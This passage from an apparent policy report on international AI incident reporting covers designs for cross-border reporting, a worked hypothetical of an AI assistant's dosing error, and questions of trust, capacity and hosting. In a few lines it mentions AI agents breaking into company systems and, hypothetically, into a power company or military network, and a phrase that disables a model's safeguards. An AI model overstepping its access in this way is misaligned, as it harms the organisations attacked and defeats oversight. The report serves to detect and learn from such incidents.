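| Choice | Options | Singapore's pilot | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning | Preventing misunderstandings |
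| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | AI users, through participating countries | One government to the other |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Serious failures, types not yet agreed | Serious incidents; first proposed for threats to national security |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm | Not public |
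| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | No penalties announced |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Not settled | A known government |
| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing among participants | Not public |

(A "situation" here is a flaw that the outside world has become exposed to, before anything has happened.)

The first choice is whether a system is meant for learning or accountability, and it affects most of the others. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely serve both purposes, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes to the agency that could impose one. They suggest building a separate system for each. Several industries already run more than one system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as pilots,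 technicians and air traffic controllers. The International Atomic Energy Agency has one system for nuclear power plants, another for fuel facilities and a third for research reactors.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes a way to make reports from many systems compatible. The scheme is "hybrid" because it combines mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. It is "federated" because government agencies, companies and non-profits keep their own systems but follow one reporting standard. CSET designed the scheme for the United States, but the same idea could suit countries that will not accept a central office. They could agree on the form and the codes first, then decide case by case what to send.

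### One dosing error in five layers

No government has proposed the whole system described here, which is reconstructed from the available evidence, but drug regulators, health networks and testing institutes already run versions of its parts. It has five layers, and each sends a different kind of information abroad.

| Layer | What crosses the border | Legal obstacle that remains | What it can detect |
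|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert | Product, version, type of harm, precaution | Secrecy rules; approval in China if the recipient enforces laws | Nothing by itself, but it tells others where to look |
| Stripped case record | Coded fields, with gaps marked | Privacy law if the recipient could identify the patient; important-data rules in China | Repeated failures of one version; some duplicates |
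| Secure sum | A masked number for each count | Possibly the same Chinese approval; masking does not remove it | More reports than expected |
| Question to national centres | A query one way, totals the other | Permission in each country; very small totals | Whether a suspected cause fits the full logs |
| Linked test result | Fictional prompts, settings, scores | Vendor's secrets; access to the model | Whether the model causes the failure, and whether a repair works |

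Suppose the hospital in country A discovers on 5 March that its assistant has multiplied a patient's dose by ten. The hospital tells its national centre, which sends an alert to a named duty officer in every member country. In the alert, the centre gives the assistant's name and model version, says the cause is unknown, and advises hospitals to check each dose against the original prescription. It does not identify the patient or the hospital. Only the vendor, which can fix the problem, is told that the assistant can order medicines without a password.

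The members would need a rule for when to send an alert. A mistake that only made one patient ill for four days could kill someone if it involved another medicine. A reasonable rule might be to send an alert when the failure could cause serious harm elsewhere and the recipients can do something about it. The rule also has to limit the number of alerts. If thirty countries each sent one a week, every duty officer would receive 1,560 a year and might stop reading them.

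The case record follows within about two weeks. It lists the patient as "over 65", the date as "first quarter", and the event as a tenfold dosing error with version 4.1. It also includes a case number that the vendor and the developer use in their own reports. The record marks the log as withheld for privacy and the vendor's instructions as withheld as a trade secret, much as drug reports mark masked fields. Marking a field "withheld for security" would be riskier, because an attacker could infer that a widely used product has a weakness. It would be safer to leave that field out until the vendor has repaired the flaw.

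#### Adding up the counts

The office now asks for counts. Suppose the earlier figures for countries A, B and C, 13 dosing errors against 5.5 expected, cover the twelve months before the alert and include the hospital's own case. A secure sum of the counts then raises the same flag as before, with a lower bound of 0.23.

The office should leave reports that arrive after the alert out of its statistics, because a warning, like a news story, can prompt extra reports. The alert makes hospitals safer, but it leaves the office with fewer usable reports that might confirm the problem.

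Running the calculation every quarter would have been more useful than running it once after the event. If the 13 errors had arrived evenly through the year, there would have been no flag after six months. After nine months, the total would have been about 10 against 4.1 expected, and the lower bound would have been about 0.11, enough to raise a flag. An office would then have had a reason to look at the model in early December, three months before the patient became ill.

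More countries would shorten the wait. If thirty countries together received 90 reports a year where 60 were expected, the same formula would produce a flag after about five months, even though the rise in each country was proportionally smaller. That is still a long delay compared with how long an AI model stays in use.

#### From a flag to a cause

Neither the flag nor the case record shows that a decimal comma was dropped. Suppose a pharmacist in country B reads that country's logs and notices that the assistant turned "0,5" into "5". The office can then ask every national centre how many of its dosing errors involved a prescription with a decimal comma. Country A's centre reports four out of four, B's four out of five and C's three out of four.

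That makes 11 out of 13. If hospital records show that two-fifths of all prescriptions in these countries contain a decimal comma, chance would produce 11 or more about once in 760 tries. The idea came from Country B's logs, though, so a fairer test leaves them out. The other two countries have seven out of eight, and chance would produce seven or more about once in 117 tries. This is good evidence, but decimals might be harder for the assistant than whole numbers.

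A laboratory in country D, which has had no errors, can settle the question by testing version 4.1 on fictional prescriptions. It finds that version 4.1 drops the decimal comma about half the time, and it publishes the result under the original case number. The developer releases version 4.2, and the laboratory finds that it gets 200 out of 200 new prescriptions with decimal commas right. The error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 wrong doses in 100,000 such prescriptions, so the national centres should keep counting errors.

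The five layers revealed the cause without the patient's notes going abroad, but only because someone in country B had the time and skill to read a log. Otherwise, the office would have known that version 4.1 produced too many dosing errors and could have told hospitals to stop using it, but it would not have learned why the errors occurred.

### States that hide or falsify reports

A government can conceal an AI failure by not reporting it, but the evidence is often in more than one country. Hugging Face made its break-in public before OpenAI identified the agents as its own, and no single government could have suppressed both disclosures. Where a company has to report the same event in Europe and California, a shared case number would make it clear if only one authority had passed the report on. Test results require even less trust, because any country with access to the model can rerun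 the tests.

Counts are much easier to falsify, especially inside a secure sum. Members could publish their yearly totals and mask only the monthly figures. This would expose a country that never reports anything, but not one that reports a plausible fraction of its incidents.

A reporting system has no good way to handle an incident that stays inside one country, involves a model made there and harms only that country's own institutions. If an AI agent disrupted a military network and the government did not report it, nobody abroad would have a copy of the evidence. Penalties for failing to report, which 玉渊谭天 favours, would not help, because other countries would first have to know about the incident.

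### Rivals who exploit what they learn

Someone who reads an incident report may learn how to cause another incident. The members can reduce this risk by sending details of the flaw only to the company that can repair it, and the general lesson to everyone else. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, similarly told EconoTimes that the United States and China might begin by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

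Delaying publication works if the flaw can be repaired. The developer of an openly available model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A warning that a certain phrase disables the model's safeguards would therefore stay useful to attackers for as long as anyone ran it, however long publication was delayed. The members could tell one another's testing institutes and hope that none of them leaked the warning, but rivals may reasonably decline to take that risk.

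Rival governments may also struggle to believe each other's alerts. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a quick message from Washington could prevent Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. But a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. To be believed, the sender might have to show the agent's instructions and logs, which would reveal how its systems work. A record of honest alerts about smaller incidents would probably help, which is a reason to use the channel often, but it would not be enough in a serious crisis.

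### Countries without the staff

Many countries do not have an agency that could run even the first layer. At a session on AI safety coordination, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that rules are not put into practice without dedicated bodies to enforce them. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank called for developing countries to get help before they deploy AI widely. Both remarks appear in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*.

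Free software and shared data, which Uppsala already offers national centres, would be a partial answer. A small country could join and receive alerts and test results with just one person who reads the messages and knows which hospitals and ministries to call. Even wealthy countries can fail to do this, as Australia's slow handling of OpenAI's email showed.

The fourth layer is much harder because someone in each country has to store the logs in a common format, check the office's query and run it. Several small countries could share a regional team, perhaps through the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), but under a strict localisation law that team could not copy the records to its own computers. It could instead write the programs and let each hospital run them.

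A regional team also can't easily read logs to look for a cause that nobody has suspected. That takes people inside the country who know both the local language and the technology. A failure that occurred only in a language spoken in one poor country might therefore go unexplained for years, and better software would not fully solve this.

### Who would run it

The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, disagree about which international body, if any, should be in charge. China supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. The OECD already has definitions and a reporting form, and the network of government testing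 institutes has experience with shared tests, but China is not a member of either.

The layered design partly avoids this dispute because full records stay in their home countries, the host sees only sums, and laboratories can publish test results without a host. Countries could also split the work, with one body maintaining the codes, another running the secure sums, and governments sending urgent alerts directly to one another.

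Singapore would be a plausible host for a first trial. It belongs to the testing network, has proposed the pilot, and has working relations with both the United States and China. Tan compared Singapore's ambitions in AI with its role as a financial centre, where companies from many countries can operate with confidence. He was speaking about commerce, but a host for incident reports would need a similar reputation.

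Case records are the layer for which no host seems acceptable to everyone. They are detailed enough to be worth stealing, and a central office would have to store them. The United States and China would probably exchange them only rarely, directly and after the event. If other countries went ahead without those two, they could still learn from their own hospitals and businesses, but they would often lack the developer's account of an incident, because most leading developers are American or Chinese.

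### Why a company would report

A drug company that conceals side effects can lose its licence to sell the drug. Most governments do not require a licence to release a general-purpose AI model, so a developer that doesn't report an incident usually risks a fine at most, and only if somebody finds out. Aviation, Wong's preferred model, differs from AI in the same way, because airlines and pilots need official permission to fly. The FAA's reporting programmes are voluntary, but the FAA already has the power to ground people.

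One good answer, from Wong's pilot, is to ask users for reports. A hospital has its own reasons to want the dosing errors to stop, and it can report them whether or not the vendor cooperates. Large buyers can also make reporting a condition of their contracts. A health ministry could buy assistants only from vendors that agree to disclose the model version, keep the logs for a set period and report failures under a shared case number. For products that governments buy in quantity, this might work nearly as well as requiring a licence.

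Developers also benefit from one another's reports, as Anthropic did when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own test runs. But a company can learn just as much from competitors' reports without filing any itself. The members could encourage reporting by sharing the more detailed lessons only with companies that contribute, though this would keep safety information from the companies that may need it most.

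None of these replies covers a near miss during a developer's internal testing. No customer sees it, no contract applies and often there is no victim. A legal duty to report would not have revealed Anthropic's January break-in any sooner, because the company did not know about it until August. Governments would also have to require developers to search their logs regularly, and would need inspectors with enough access to confirm the searches took place.
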